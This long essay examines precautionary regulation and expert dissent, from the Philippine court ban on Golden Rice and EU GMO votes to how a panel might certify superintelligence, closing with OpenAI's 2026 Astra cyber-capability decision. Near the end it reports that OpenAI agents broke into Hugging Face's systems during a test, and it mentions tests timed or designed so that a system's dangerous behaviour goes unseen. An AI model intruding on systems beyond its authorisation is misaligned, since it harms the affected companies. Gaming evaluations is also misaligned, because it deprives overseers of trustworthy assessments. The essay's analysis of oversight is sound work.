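Under Philippine court rules, when there is no full scientific certainty about whether an activity damages the environment, judges must apply the precautionary principle and give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. According to the annotations to the rules, the principle is a last resort, and the case for it is strongest when the harm is uncertain but could be both serious and irreversible.

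Ong found all of these conditions present. The experts' evidence suggested to her that "no consensus could be reached" on whether the crops were safe or harmful. The burden of proof therefore fell on the agencies and institutes behind the crops, because they wanted to change the status quo. She accepted that a comprehensive literature shows that genetically modified food is safe. But the opponents had submitted "independent studies and anecdotes", so the court could not rule out serious harm.

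No amount of research could meet that standard, which also gives weak evidence a lot of weight. A community doctor testified that skin complaints had become more common near fields of insect-resistant maize, but admitted he hadn't been able to do a complete study. Even if he was right, his finding might not apply to Golden Rice, which doesn't make an insecticide as that maize does. The opponents' experts said that Golden Rice yielded a third less than the variety it came from. The other side answered that this was true of an earlier version, not the one the court was considering.

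According to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, the decision cited a lack of certainty about the crops' effects, "good or bad". But the court's three conditions concerned only the bad effects, and none required considering how a refusal would affect children or farmers. For eggplant, the status quo was itself dangerous, yet nobody had to prove that spraying insecticides was safe. Witnesses said that the pest can destroy 80% of a crop, and that farmers fight it with insecticides that harm people, bees and spiders.

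The court had some grounds for criticising the safety review. A former chairman of the committee that recommended approval testified that it had reviewed scientific literature but done no experiments. He also confirmed that it hadn't studied contamination after regulators issued the commercial permit. One of the opponents' experts complained that the developers had answered "not applicable" to 44 of 48 questions on a health form. The court could have addressed these gaps by ordering the missing studies and setting a date to review them.

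The court barred commercial growing of Golden Rice and Bt eggplant until the agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements", TRT World reports. Galvez (2024) reported in *CA halts planting of Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* that the court also halted field tests of genetically modified organisms in general until the government improved its risk assessments. That would have kept developers from collecting some of the evidence the court wanted. In August 2024 the court deleted one item of its order on due-process grounds but kept the commercial ban on both crops, according to the Inquirer.

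In a similar earlier case, the Supreme Court blocked field trials of Bt eggplant in December 2015 on precautionary grounds. Seven months later it set that decision aside because the trials had already finished, adding that a ruling would tend to hinder scientific progress. The developers could then continue their work, although nobody had persuaded the judges that the crop was safe.

PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the 2024 ruling. The country's science academy also objected that the decision "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations, and 50 of its members had signed its position by the end of that April, according to NAST PHL's *766 more National Scientists Academicians and top scientists signed the National Academy* (2024). These optimists were among the nation's most senior scientists, but their dissent had no practical effect because only the courts could lift the ban.

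In December 2025, the date of the latest account of the appeal, the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to a US Department of Agriculture report described in the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to support the two crops had also stopped.

### Denying a consensus without showing harm

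The opponents' argument that scientists hadn't reached a consensus was not new. In January 2015 the journal *Environmental Sciences Europe* published *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a statement by Angelika Hilbeck and 14 co-authors that more than 300 researchers had signed. One of the co-authors, Ricarda Steinbrecher, later testified against Golden Rice in the Philippine case.

The signatories said the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to show whether genetically modified crops are safe or unsafe. They cited a 2011 review that found about as many research groups raising serious concerns as reporting that the crops were safe, and that most of the reassuring studies came from companies that sell the crops. They complained that companies restrict independent researchers' access to seeds, and that nobody had tracked the health of people who eat the crops. They noted that more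 than 160 countries had agreed to have each modified organism assessed individually.

The complaint about access to seeds is a good reason to want more independent research, but the other complaints are weaker. Counting research groups gives a careless experiment the same weight as a careful one. Governments also assess every new medicine individually, which doesn't mean that scientists are divided over whether medicines in general are safe.

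The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a much larger review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, in 2016. A committee of 20 experts examined more than 900 studies and invited critics of the crops to speak. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified crops since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people ate far less of them. The trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions did not suggest that the crops caused harm. The committee found no substantiated evidence that modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

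The committee cautioned that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect, and reported that some weeds and insects had evolved resistance, a serious problem for farmers. Most of its evidence concerned maize, soybeans and cotton. A witness for the Philippine developers told the court that the review had found no unintended consequences or adverse effects on health, a stronger claim than the committee had made.

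A reader could accept most of the factual claims in both documents. The committee looked for harm and didn't find it, while the signatories said that nobody had conclusively proved safety. The signatories' claim is much easier to defend than a claim that a crop causes cancer, which requires evidence that other researchers can check. To support the claim that there is no consensus, they need only enough qualified people to sign, because the signatures are themselves evidence for it. Refuting any one of their studies would leave that evidence in place.

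A list of 300 names also doesn't show how many scientists declined to sign. The 2016 letter in which more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to stop opposing Golden Rice has the same flaw. A survey is more informative. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed said that genetically modified food was generally safe to eat. That would meet an 80% threshold for consensus but not a 90% one.

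### Deadlock in the European Union

The European Union doesn't require scientists to agree before it approves a modified crop, but it does ask its member governments to vote. The procedure has five steps:

1. A company applies to a national authority, which passes the application to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). If farmers are to grow the crop in Europe, a national authority also assesses the environmental risks.
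2. EFSA gives a scientific opinion. Its target is six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more data, so the opinion can take years.
3. The European Commission proposes a decision to a committee of national representatives. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and so does rejection.
4. If neither side has enough votes, the proposal goes to an appeal committee with the same voting rule.
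5. If that committee is also deadlocked, the Commission decides.

Four EU countries with just over 35% of the population can prevent a majority for approval, and abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Governments therefore deadlock on almost every application, even when EFSA's opinion is favourable. The Commission then usually approves the crop for imported food and animal feed, so a few doubtful governments can delay it but not block it.

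Crops that farmers want to grow in Europe have done much worse. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The next year, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize and five supported it, but votes were weighted by country size and the 19 fell short of the majority needed to reject it. The rules then required the Commission to approve the maize, but it didn't, and years later farmers still couldn't plant 1507.

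Since 2015, EU countries have also been able to ban growing an approved crop on their own territory. They can cite reasons such as land use, farm policy or effects on rural communities, but not disagreement with EFSA's assessment of environmental risk. Seventeen countries and several regions opted out that year. This sensibly separates evidence from values, because a government that dislikes industrial farming no longer has to claim that a crop is unsafe.

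The EU is loosening its rules for newer techniques that edit a plant's existing genes. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the same law as older modified crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed to treat many of them like conventional plants, provided the changes are limited and could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. The deal excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides. It needed formal approval from both sides, and the rules will apply only two years after they enter into force. Golden Rice wouldn't benefit, because it contains genes from maize and a bacterium.

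### How much of the delay was due to regulation

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They also calculated that if officials had weighed costs against benefits in deciding to delay approval, the officials must have thought it would cost the country at least $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman saw this figure as a measure of the opponents' political power.

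The estimate assumes a modest benefit of about 140,000 life-years a year, roughly 6% of the 2.3 million healthy years that another team had estimated India was losing annually to vitamin A deficiency. The starting date is the weak point. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that India could have approved the rice in 2002, but the version that existed then contained very little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much came out only in 2005.

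Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and technology, argued in a 2016 article that opponents weren't the main reason Golden Rice still wasn't ready. Breeders had struggled to put the new trait into varieties that farmers would want to plant. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading version yielded less than comparable local rice. Protesters had destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but Stone and Glover thought this had made little difference.

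They are probably right about most of the delay before 2017, when PhilRice applied for permission. Regulation may have made the breeding harder, because approval covers one particular gene insertion, and breeders who find a flaw in theirs must start again with another. Still, it isn't fair to blame all 1.4 million lost life-years on a demand for consensus.

The court alone has caused the delay since April 2024, because by then the breeders had finished, the regulators had approved the rice and PhilRice had registered the seed. The harm from this delay is much smaller than Wesseler and Zilberman's figure, since it affects one country for a few years. One of the opponents' experts also told the court that vitamin A deficiency was no longer a major health problem in the Philippines. The case is good evidence that a veto can happen, but it doesn't show that vetoes have already caused the loss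 of millions of years of life.

### Sunstein's objection and two replies

Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting, and he uses Golden Rice as an example. Planting the rice might damage the environment, but refusing to plant it might leave children to go blind. Sunstein concludes that people who think the principle gives an answer have noticed only some of the risks.

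He explains their choice of risks partly by psychology. Vivid dangers come to mind easily, natural things seem safer than artificial ones, and people mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. The Court of Appeals' rule builds in this last bias. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to change the status quo, so contamination from a new crop counts as a harm, while continuing blindness counts only as part of the status quo.

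The European Commission had already offered a way out of this deadlock in its 2000 *Communication on the precautionary principle*. It said that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the level of protection a government wants and consistent with measures taken on similar products. Governments should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Measures should also be provisional, with officials reviewing them as new evidence arrives and someone responsible for producing that evidence. Governments should still take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

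The Commission's conditions address Sunstein's objection because they require governments to take the blind children into account. But precaution then no longer settles a case by itself, and a government may weigh the harms and decide to go ahead. The Philippine ban meets these conditions poorly. The court set no date for a review, and the ban is hard to reconcile with how the country treats similar crops. Farmers there grow modified maize on 741,000 hectares, according to the Manila Bulletin. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that regulators have also approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, over MASIPAG's objections.

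Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, proposed a different solution with four colleagues in 2014. They would reserve the precautionary principle for threats of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as the global ecosystem, and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They treat ruin differently because small risks of it add up, as in the earlier example of 49 AI systems a year. Even if each new technology has only a one-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does is 1% after 100 technologies and 63% after 10,000.

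This also answers Sunstein, because leaving children without vitamin A is a terrible harm but not ruin, so the principle applies to only one side of the choice. Taleb and his colleagues argue that modified crops do threaten ruin, because their genes could spread worldwide and people would plant the same few varieties everywhere. They say that using famine to argue for such crops is like urging a poor person to play Russian roulette for money.

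Limiting the precautionary principle to risks of ruin is more convincing than applying it to Golden Rice. If a conceivable route to ruin is enough to invoke the principle, opponents can find one for almost any technology, and the principle again leads to paralysis. It is particularly hard to see how Golden Rice could lead to ruin. Rice mostly pollinates itself, and one of the opponents' own experts said its pollen travels 110 metres. The added genes don't help a plant resist insects or herbicides, so they would give a wild relative no obvious advantage. An organic farmer could lose her certificate because of contamination, but that is a local harm that money could repair.

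Superintelligence fits the definition of ruin much better than Golden Rice does. But neither Taleb's rule nor Tegmark's argument that even one mistake is too many determines how strict the safety standard should be.

### How the safety test became a veto

Regulators approved Golden Rice despite disagreement among experts. MASIPAG and Greenpeace had been objecting since 2017, but the regulators asked whether it was as safe as ordinary rice, a question evidence could answer. Putting the burden of proof on developers doesn't create a veto. The FDA puts it on companies too, but tells them what kind of trial it expects. When European governments deadlock over an imported crop, the Commission still makes a decision.

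The Court of Appeals put the burden of proof on the developers and treated the disagreement itself as the reason for refusal. Opponents could therefore block approval by keeping the scientific argument going, even if they never won it. Because the court asked for "proof of safety" without saying how much evidence would be enough, the developers couldn't know which study to do next. The court also let general doubts about genetic modification count against Golden Rice, and no experiment on that one crop can remove them.

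A certification panel could avoid much of this by asking objectors what harm they expect and what result would change their minds. It could then order the relevant test and set a date for reconsidering the refusal. This would have suited Golden Rice, because researchers can measure its vitamin content and how far its pollen spreads. It would work less well for superintelligence if the feared danger appears only in systems too powerful to test. A panel would then have to estimate how likely that danger is. The Court of Appeals didn't have to, because under its rule any serious harm it couldn't rule out was enough to block approval.

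## Climate science and a rule for discounting dissent

Opponents of Golden Rice stopped a product by keeping a disagreement alive. People can use the same tactic to prevent regulation, and *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) proposed a test for when such dissent harms science. The test is the most direct philosophical argument for treating dissents unequally, and it counts mainly against people who play down a danger. It doesn't transfer well to superintelligence. Three of its four conditions concern the stakes and who bears them, so they would count against most optimists however good their evidence was. The other condition needs standards of evidence that hardly exist yet.

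### The attack on the hockey stick graph

In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a graph of temperatures in the northern hemisphere since 1400. The line rises so sharply in the twentieth century that people call it the hockey stick.

In 2003, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed that bad data had produced the hockey stick shape. According to Biddle and Leuschner, the two critics had used an incorrect version of the data. In 2005 they blamed a statistical choice instead. Mann's team had used principal component analysis, which reduces a large set of measurements, in this case tree rings, to a few main patterns. McIntyre and McKitrick said the hockey stick disappeared if they centred the tree-ring data on a long-term average instead of the twentieth-century average. But they had used a rule for choosing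 patterns that excluded the one showing global warming, as if it were noise.

Climate scientists soon dismissed both papers, but politicians went on using them. Senator James Inhofe cited the first against a 2003 bill to limit emissions. In June 2005 Representative Joe Barton demanded Mann's computer code, his funding sources and a history of his research, and Mann had to hire lawyers. In a later review, the National Academy of Sciences found with high confidence that the planet was at its warmest in 400 years, but it had less confidence in temperature estimates for earlier centuries.

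Biddle and Leuschner think such dissent slows science in two ways. Scientists spend time answering objections they have already answered, and some become afraid to study certain questions or to state their conclusions firmly. Mann's case clearly shows the first effect. For the second, they cite studies showing that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had underestimated emissions and sea level rise. Fear of being called alarmist may be one reason for the underestimates, but scientists also generally try to avoid false positives, and Biddle and Leuschner admit that the question needs more research.

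They take much of this history from Mann's own book, so it isn't a neutral account. But a separate 2007 analysis confirmed the problem with the discarded pattern.

### Why a bad motive isn't enough

The American Enterprise Institute, the think tank that later objected to the Statement on Superintelligence, once offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. Most people would say the offer was wrong because it paid for a conclusion or because the institute had a political agenda.

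Biddle and Leuschner don't think either reason is sufficient. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and they can use good theories to predict which results to expect. A desire for money or fame can even help a field by leading people to study what others have neglected. Research would suffer if the people doing it cared *only* about money, but it is very hard to prove that anyone does, and some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say. So Biddle and Leuschner look at the research itself and at who would suffer if it were wrong.

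### The four conditions

Their account relies on inductive risk, the problem that Rudner and Jeffrey debated. When the claim is that a product is dangerous, a false alarm mainly hurts the companies that make it, which Biddle and Leuschner call a producer risk. Missing a real danger is a public risk. On their account, dissent from a claim harms science if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences outside science.
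2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles oestrogen, shows how a study can violate a standard. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Every experiment involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, but toxicologists had an explicit convention that test animals should respond to the kind of substance being studied. The studies using that strain violated this convention, so their results were biased and didn't merely reflect different values.

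The hockey stick papers meet all four conditions, according to Biddle and Leuschner. The disputed claim is that people are warming the climate, and wrongly rejecting it would lead to floods, droughts and rising seas. The critics violated a basic standard by discarding data without making sure that it was noise. This made them more likely to find no unusual warming, which protected industries that emit greenhouse gases from needless limits. Those industries would bear most of the cost of a false alarm, while people in poor countries and future generations would suffer most from a missed danger. Biddle and Leuschner concede that consumers would pay for a false alarm too.

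A test for damage to *knowledge* that depends on who would be hurt may seem odd. Biddle and Leuschner defend it with the example of a shoddy paper attacking Einstein's theory that simultaneity is relative. Physicists could ignore the paper, because no industry would promote it and no politician would question them about it. Poor research on a question with money at stake gets more attention than its quality justifies. Biddle and Leuschner accept that a paper that does damage in one country might do none in another that lacks networks for spreading it.

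### Cases the conditions miss

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann criticised the account in their 2018 book *The Fight against Doubt*. Miller describes two of their objections in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*

They point out that the conditions about producers miss some of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who say that childhood vaccines are unsafe, work against the interests of drug companies. Climate scepticism helps some producers but hurts companies that sell alternative energy. A test that misses the campaign against vaccines isn't much use to a regulator, though these cases don't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never claimed that all harmful dissent meets their conditions.

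De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that anyone can apply the condition about standards, because the two sides often disagree about whether someone has broken a rule. One group of researchers can call something noise that another group calls a signal, as happened with the hockey stick. Zamora Bonilla (2020), reviewing *The Fight Against Doubt*, adds that scientists often share a standard only because it is broadly defined.

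*The Fight against Doubt* recommends worrying less about identifying bad dissent and more about whether the public trusts scientists. Furman's review recounts the book's main example. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to scientists outside the mainstream, which led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. If he had trusted the mainstream, those dissenters wouldn't have mattered. This is good long-term advice, and it avoids the mistake of treating a checklist as proof. But it doesn't help a panel that has a flawed study in front of it and must make a decision this month.

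### Miller's and Paetkau's repairs

Miller keeps the aim of Biddle and Leuschner's account but replaces its conditions. In his version, dissent is inappropriate if *any* of three things is true:

- It came from a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying.
- Accepting it would distribute the risks of error unjustly.
- It uses a threshold for evidence outside the accepted range.

None of these conditions mentions producers, so Miller can condemn AIDS denial even though it hurts drug companies. His condition about evidence also allows a range of standards. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Miller says a limit of 6% would also work, but 45% would not. He also rules out designing a study so that it can't reach an unwelcome result. In his example, an industry scientist fed ladybirds genetically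 modified maize, and nearly all of them were dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the scientist stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe.

Miller leaves it to public debate to decide which processes are legitimate and which distributions of risk are just. That is reasonable, but the two sides often disagree about those very questions. He also holds that an unjust distribution of risk is enough to condemn a dissent, on the grounds that values and evidence can't be fully separated. A panel that discounted an optimist's evidence for this reason would count the stakes twice.

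Sometimes the two sides disagree about the risk itself. AIDS deniers said the treatment caused the symptoms, so in their view treating patients was the unjust risk. Miller says to go with whichever side's view is more likely to rest on knowledge. A consensus probably rests on knowledge if its members mean the same things by their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence and come from varied backgrounds. This test works for AIDS because there is a consensus to assess.

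Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, returns to the original four conditions but no longer requires all of them to hold. He treats each as a matter of degree and weighs them together. Dissent about vaccines can then count as harmful because it does badly on severity and standards, even if it doesn't protect producers. Paetkau's version also distinguishes slightly harmful dissent from very harmful dissent, and the judgement can change as the evidence does. But someone has to decide how much each condition should count, and people who disagree about a dissenter may disagree about that too.

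*On epistemically detrimental dissent* offers a simpler account. It argues that harmful dissent requires only skewed science and effective publicity, and that severe consequences and outside agendas just make it easier to produce. This account has the advantage of applying equally to false reassurance and false alarm.

### An optimist before the panel

Philosophers developed all these accounts in response to disputes such as those over climate, tobacco and AIDS. Applying the accounts to superintelligence is an extrapolation, and those philosophers are not responsible for the results.

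The ninth member of the panel in the opening example says that the safety tests are absurdly strict. He rejects the claim that a system failing those tests is too dangerous to release. If he is wrong, the consequences could be as severe as any imaginable, so he meets the first condition. But every optimist about superintelligence meets it, including those who are right, so the condition can't help a panel distinguish them from those who are wrong.

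He also seems to meet the condition about producers. Anyone who wants a looser standard accepts more missed dangers in return for fewer false alarms, and false alarms cost developers money. But if a wrongly refused system would have cured diseases, sick people bear much of the loss, so it is misleading to call that loss a producer risk.

The condition about different people is harder to apply. Keith Douglas, a columnist who discussed the four conditions in *Keith's Conundrums* (2021), noted that a dissenter could avoid meeting it by saying that the affected party is humanity. An optimist about superintelligence could say this truthfully, because extinction would kill developers along with everyone else. Still, developers would collect most of the profit and make up a tiny fraction of the dead, so a panel could reasonably find that the optimist partly meets the condition.

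Whether his dissent can be discounted therefore depends almost entirely on whether his research violates established standards, and he may not have done any. If he accepts the panel's estimate of the danger and argues only that it has set the threshold too low, he is making a moral argument. The four conditions don't cover moral arguments, because they require dissenting research.

### A pessimist who blocks a safe system

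The eighth member calls the system dangerous, so the claim she disputes is that it is safe enough. If that claim is true and she persuades the panel to reject it, the consequences could be severe, since even a year's delay might lead to millions of deaths. Her research could also be careless. But the rule covers only dissent that protects producers at the public's expense, and she wants producers to bear a loss to protect the public. She therefore can't meet all four conditions, however bad her evidence is.

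The four conditions also miss the campaign against vaccines, because it too is pessimist dissent. That campaign has helped bring back diseases that vaccines had almost eliminated. A panel that filtered dissent using only these conditions would catch some false reassurance but let nearly all false alarms through.

An exception is a pessimist who works for a producer. An established AI company that exaggerates the danger of a competitor's system protects its own sales, while the public loses a useful product.

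| Condition | Hockey stick critics, according to Biddle and Leuschner | Optimist who wants a looser standard | Independent pessimist who blocks a safe system | Established company that exaggerates a rival's danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences if wrong | yes | yes | possibly | possibly |
| Violation of standards | yes | depends on the research | depends on the research | depends on the research |
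| Producers protected at the public's expense | yes | usually | no | yes |
| Risks fall on different people | largely | partly | partly | largely |

Paetkau's changes would let a panel count a careless pessimist's errors against her, but they could also make things worse for a careful optimist. Suppose a panel scores each condition from 0 to 1 and adds the scores. An optimist with flawless research might get 1 for severity, 0 for standards, 1 for protecting producers and 0.5 for different people, a total of 2.5. An independent pessimist whose research violates every standard might get 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, a total of 2. The careful expert then looks more harmful than the careless one. These scores are invented, and giving standards more weight would reverse the order, but that only confirms that the panel's judgment should depend mainly on the quality of the evidence.

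Under Miller's account, either expert's position might be unjust. The optimist would impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it, while the pessimist would impose a delay on old or ill people who may not live to see it end. To decide which is unjust, Miller would ask which side's view of the danger rests on knowledge. But there is no consensus on superintelligence to assess, and experts don't even agree on what the word means.

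### Whether there is a standard to violate

A scientific convention lets readers judge how reliable a result is without knowing the person who produced it. Toxicologists had such a convention about rats, but there is none for superintelligence, because researchers haven't agreed which tests, or how many, would show that a system more capable than humans is safe. Read literally, the standards condition requires someone to have broken an existing convention, so it can't be met here, and unless it is met, Biddle and Leuschner's account can't be used to judge anyone.

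But some rules of honest research apply even in a new field. A developer who stops a test just before dangerous behaviour usually appears, or who uses only tests that the system can recognise, is doing what the ladybird researcher did.

Pessimists can break the same rules. Suppose a harmless system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing an alarming answer on each attempt. A researcher who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99%. If she publishes the alarming answer without saying how many attempts it took, she hides the fact readers most need. The newness of AI safety as a field doesn't excuse this kind of conduct on either side.

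A panel can also create standards by announcing before an assessment which tests it will use, how many runs it requires and what result counts as a pass. Experts who quietly depart from that plan violate a definite standard, but an optimist can openly argue that the plan is too strict without violating it. If the panel treated that argument as a violation, nobody could correct a bad standard. Miller accepts that a conventional standard may strike the wrong balance between errors, so his account allows this kind of complaint.

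His accepted range may be the most useful idea here, because a panel can often recognise an unreasonable threshold without agreeing on the best one. The range excludes an optimist who would call a system safe whatever the tests found, and a pessimist who demands proof of zero risk. It therefore excludes the six experts in the earlier example who would object to every system, if they present their votes as findings about a particular one.

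The rule doesn't cover a pessimist who says that *existing* tests can't distinguish a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one. She hasn't set an impossible threshold, and she may well be right. But if she can't describe any evidence that could distinguish them, she is objecting to building such systems at all.

### Honest critics

In 2006 the American campaign group Action on Smoking and Health claimed that 30 minutes of secondhand smoke could raise a nonsmoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to that of a smoker. Siegel (2007), in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, found no evidence for this in healthy people. The study behind the claim had measured a change in how well the lining of the arteries worked, but found no effect on resting blood flow to the heart. A single fatty meal can cause a similar change in the artery lining.

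Siegel supported tobacco control and accepted that breathing other people's smoke for years causes heart disease. He worried that false claims would make the movement lose credibility. By his own account, colleagues accused him of taking industry money and expelled him from an email list.

Three of the four conditions could plausibly count against him. People might die if he was wrong, his conclusion was convenient for tobacco companies, and his mistake would harm nonsmokers. Only the fourth condition, the quality of his evidence, clears him, and his accusers would have had to read his paper to find that out.

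Editors and reviewers can apply such a rule without announcing it. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* that challenged a central belief in conservation biology. According to *The Science Police* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a reviewer argued that the paper's "large policy implications" raised the standard for acceptance. If reviewers raise the standard only for reassuring results, the published evidence will look more alarming than what researchers found.

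Scholars disagree about whether anyone should single out harmful dissent. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, call the practice "both misguided and dangerous". Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving harmful dissent alone can be misguided and dangerous too, and that acting against it is sometimes the best option. The history of tobacco supports Nash, since decades of contrarian research contributed to illness and death. But tobacco's defenders were disputing a link that other scientists had already established. For superintelligence, a panel would have to decide which dissent was harmful before anyone knew how large the danger was.

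Silencing optimists would also make warnings less reliable. Suppose that an alarming test has a 20% chance of being flawed, that someone will point out the flaw 90% of the time if there is one, and that nobody complains about a sound test. If the panel hears no complaint, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%. But if fear of being called an industry apologist halves the chance that someone speaks up, hearing no complaint lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 12%.

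A safer approach is to publish dissents rather than discount them. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses proposals for expert committees to issue minority reports, much as US Supreme Court justices write dissenting opinions. A panel that published dissents could still reject a badly designed study, but it would have to explain what was wrong with it, and outsiders could check whether the panel had held studies on the other side to the same standard.

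### Alarm as a competitive tactic

Critics also accuse leading AI companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to keep out competitors, which is the opposite of manufacturing doubt. If certification requires $100 million of testing, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but twice the annual revenue of one that earns $50 million. The larger company could therefore benefit from a standard stricter than safety requires, even though it has to meet the standard too. Ball fears that established groups would use an approval process as a cudgel, and that concern applies to AI companies as well as to the industries they threaten.

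A company's warning isn't necessarily false because the company would gain from the alarm. De Melo-Martín and Intemann mention Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC and had a financial interest in alternative energy. A rule against hearing from anyone with money at stake would have excluded both men, even though they were on the side with the better evidence. If a panel accepts that a financial interest doesn't discredit people who warn of danger, it has to accept the same for optimists with shares in AI companies.

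A company's warning about its own next model, like an employee's warning, deserves extra weight because it goes against the company's interest. A company gives up nothing when it warns only about its rivals' models or proposes a rule that exempts systems already on sale. In those cases, the panel should insist on seeing the evidence and have someone else repeat the tests.

The danger can also be real even if the proposed rule mainly serves the company proposing it. In that case, the panel can believe the warning and still choose a different rule, such as one that charges large developers more and uses the money to pay for small developers' tests.

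## Decisions to release or withhold AI models in 2026

Several times in 2026, an AI company or the US government restricted a powerful model before anyone had proved it dangerous. Warnings took effect on less evidence than complaints that the restrictions went too far. But company executives and a cabinet secretary made the decisions, not an independent panel, so a warning took effect only if they chose to act on it.

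### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These abilities fall into three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In each area, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

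Tests don't always show whether a model has reached a level such as OpenAI's High in biology, which means that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can use other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI admitted in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the product could give a novice such help, but it treated the product as High anyway and added safeguards, such as refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon. Fortune (2025) quotes one of the company's researchers, who thought that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI later gave the same explanation for rating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

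This practice puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a model is harmless. It seems to be a habit rather than a written rule, because the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. But the framework also gives a good reason for caution. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than a test that finds one.

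The practice is also easier to defend than a ban would be, because a High rating only requires safeguards. Suppose that omitting needed safeguards would be 50 times as bad as adding unneeded ones. By the formula for the permission threshold, OpenAI should add safeguards if the chance of the dangerous ability is above about 2%. If no safeguards were available, and withholding a harmless model would be ten times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, OpenAI should withhold the model only if the chance was above about 17%. An expert who can't rule out the ability can therefore still favour release.

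However, "rule out" has no numerical threshold, so a sceptic inside the company can't tell how much evidence would lower a rating. Golden Rice's developers similarly couldn't tell what would count as "proof of safety".

No one on OpenAI's technical side has a veto. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint for one-year terms, reviews the tests and makes recommendations, but under the framework it expressly has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. Employees can raise concerns about how the company applies the policy, which could include a complaint that it is too strict.

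### How suspicion about Astra became a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks in a forthcoming model called Astra. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on a few days of tests and the opinions of experts.

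OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. For a model known to be Critical, its 2025 framework went further and required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In July, during a test, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards urgently. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August.

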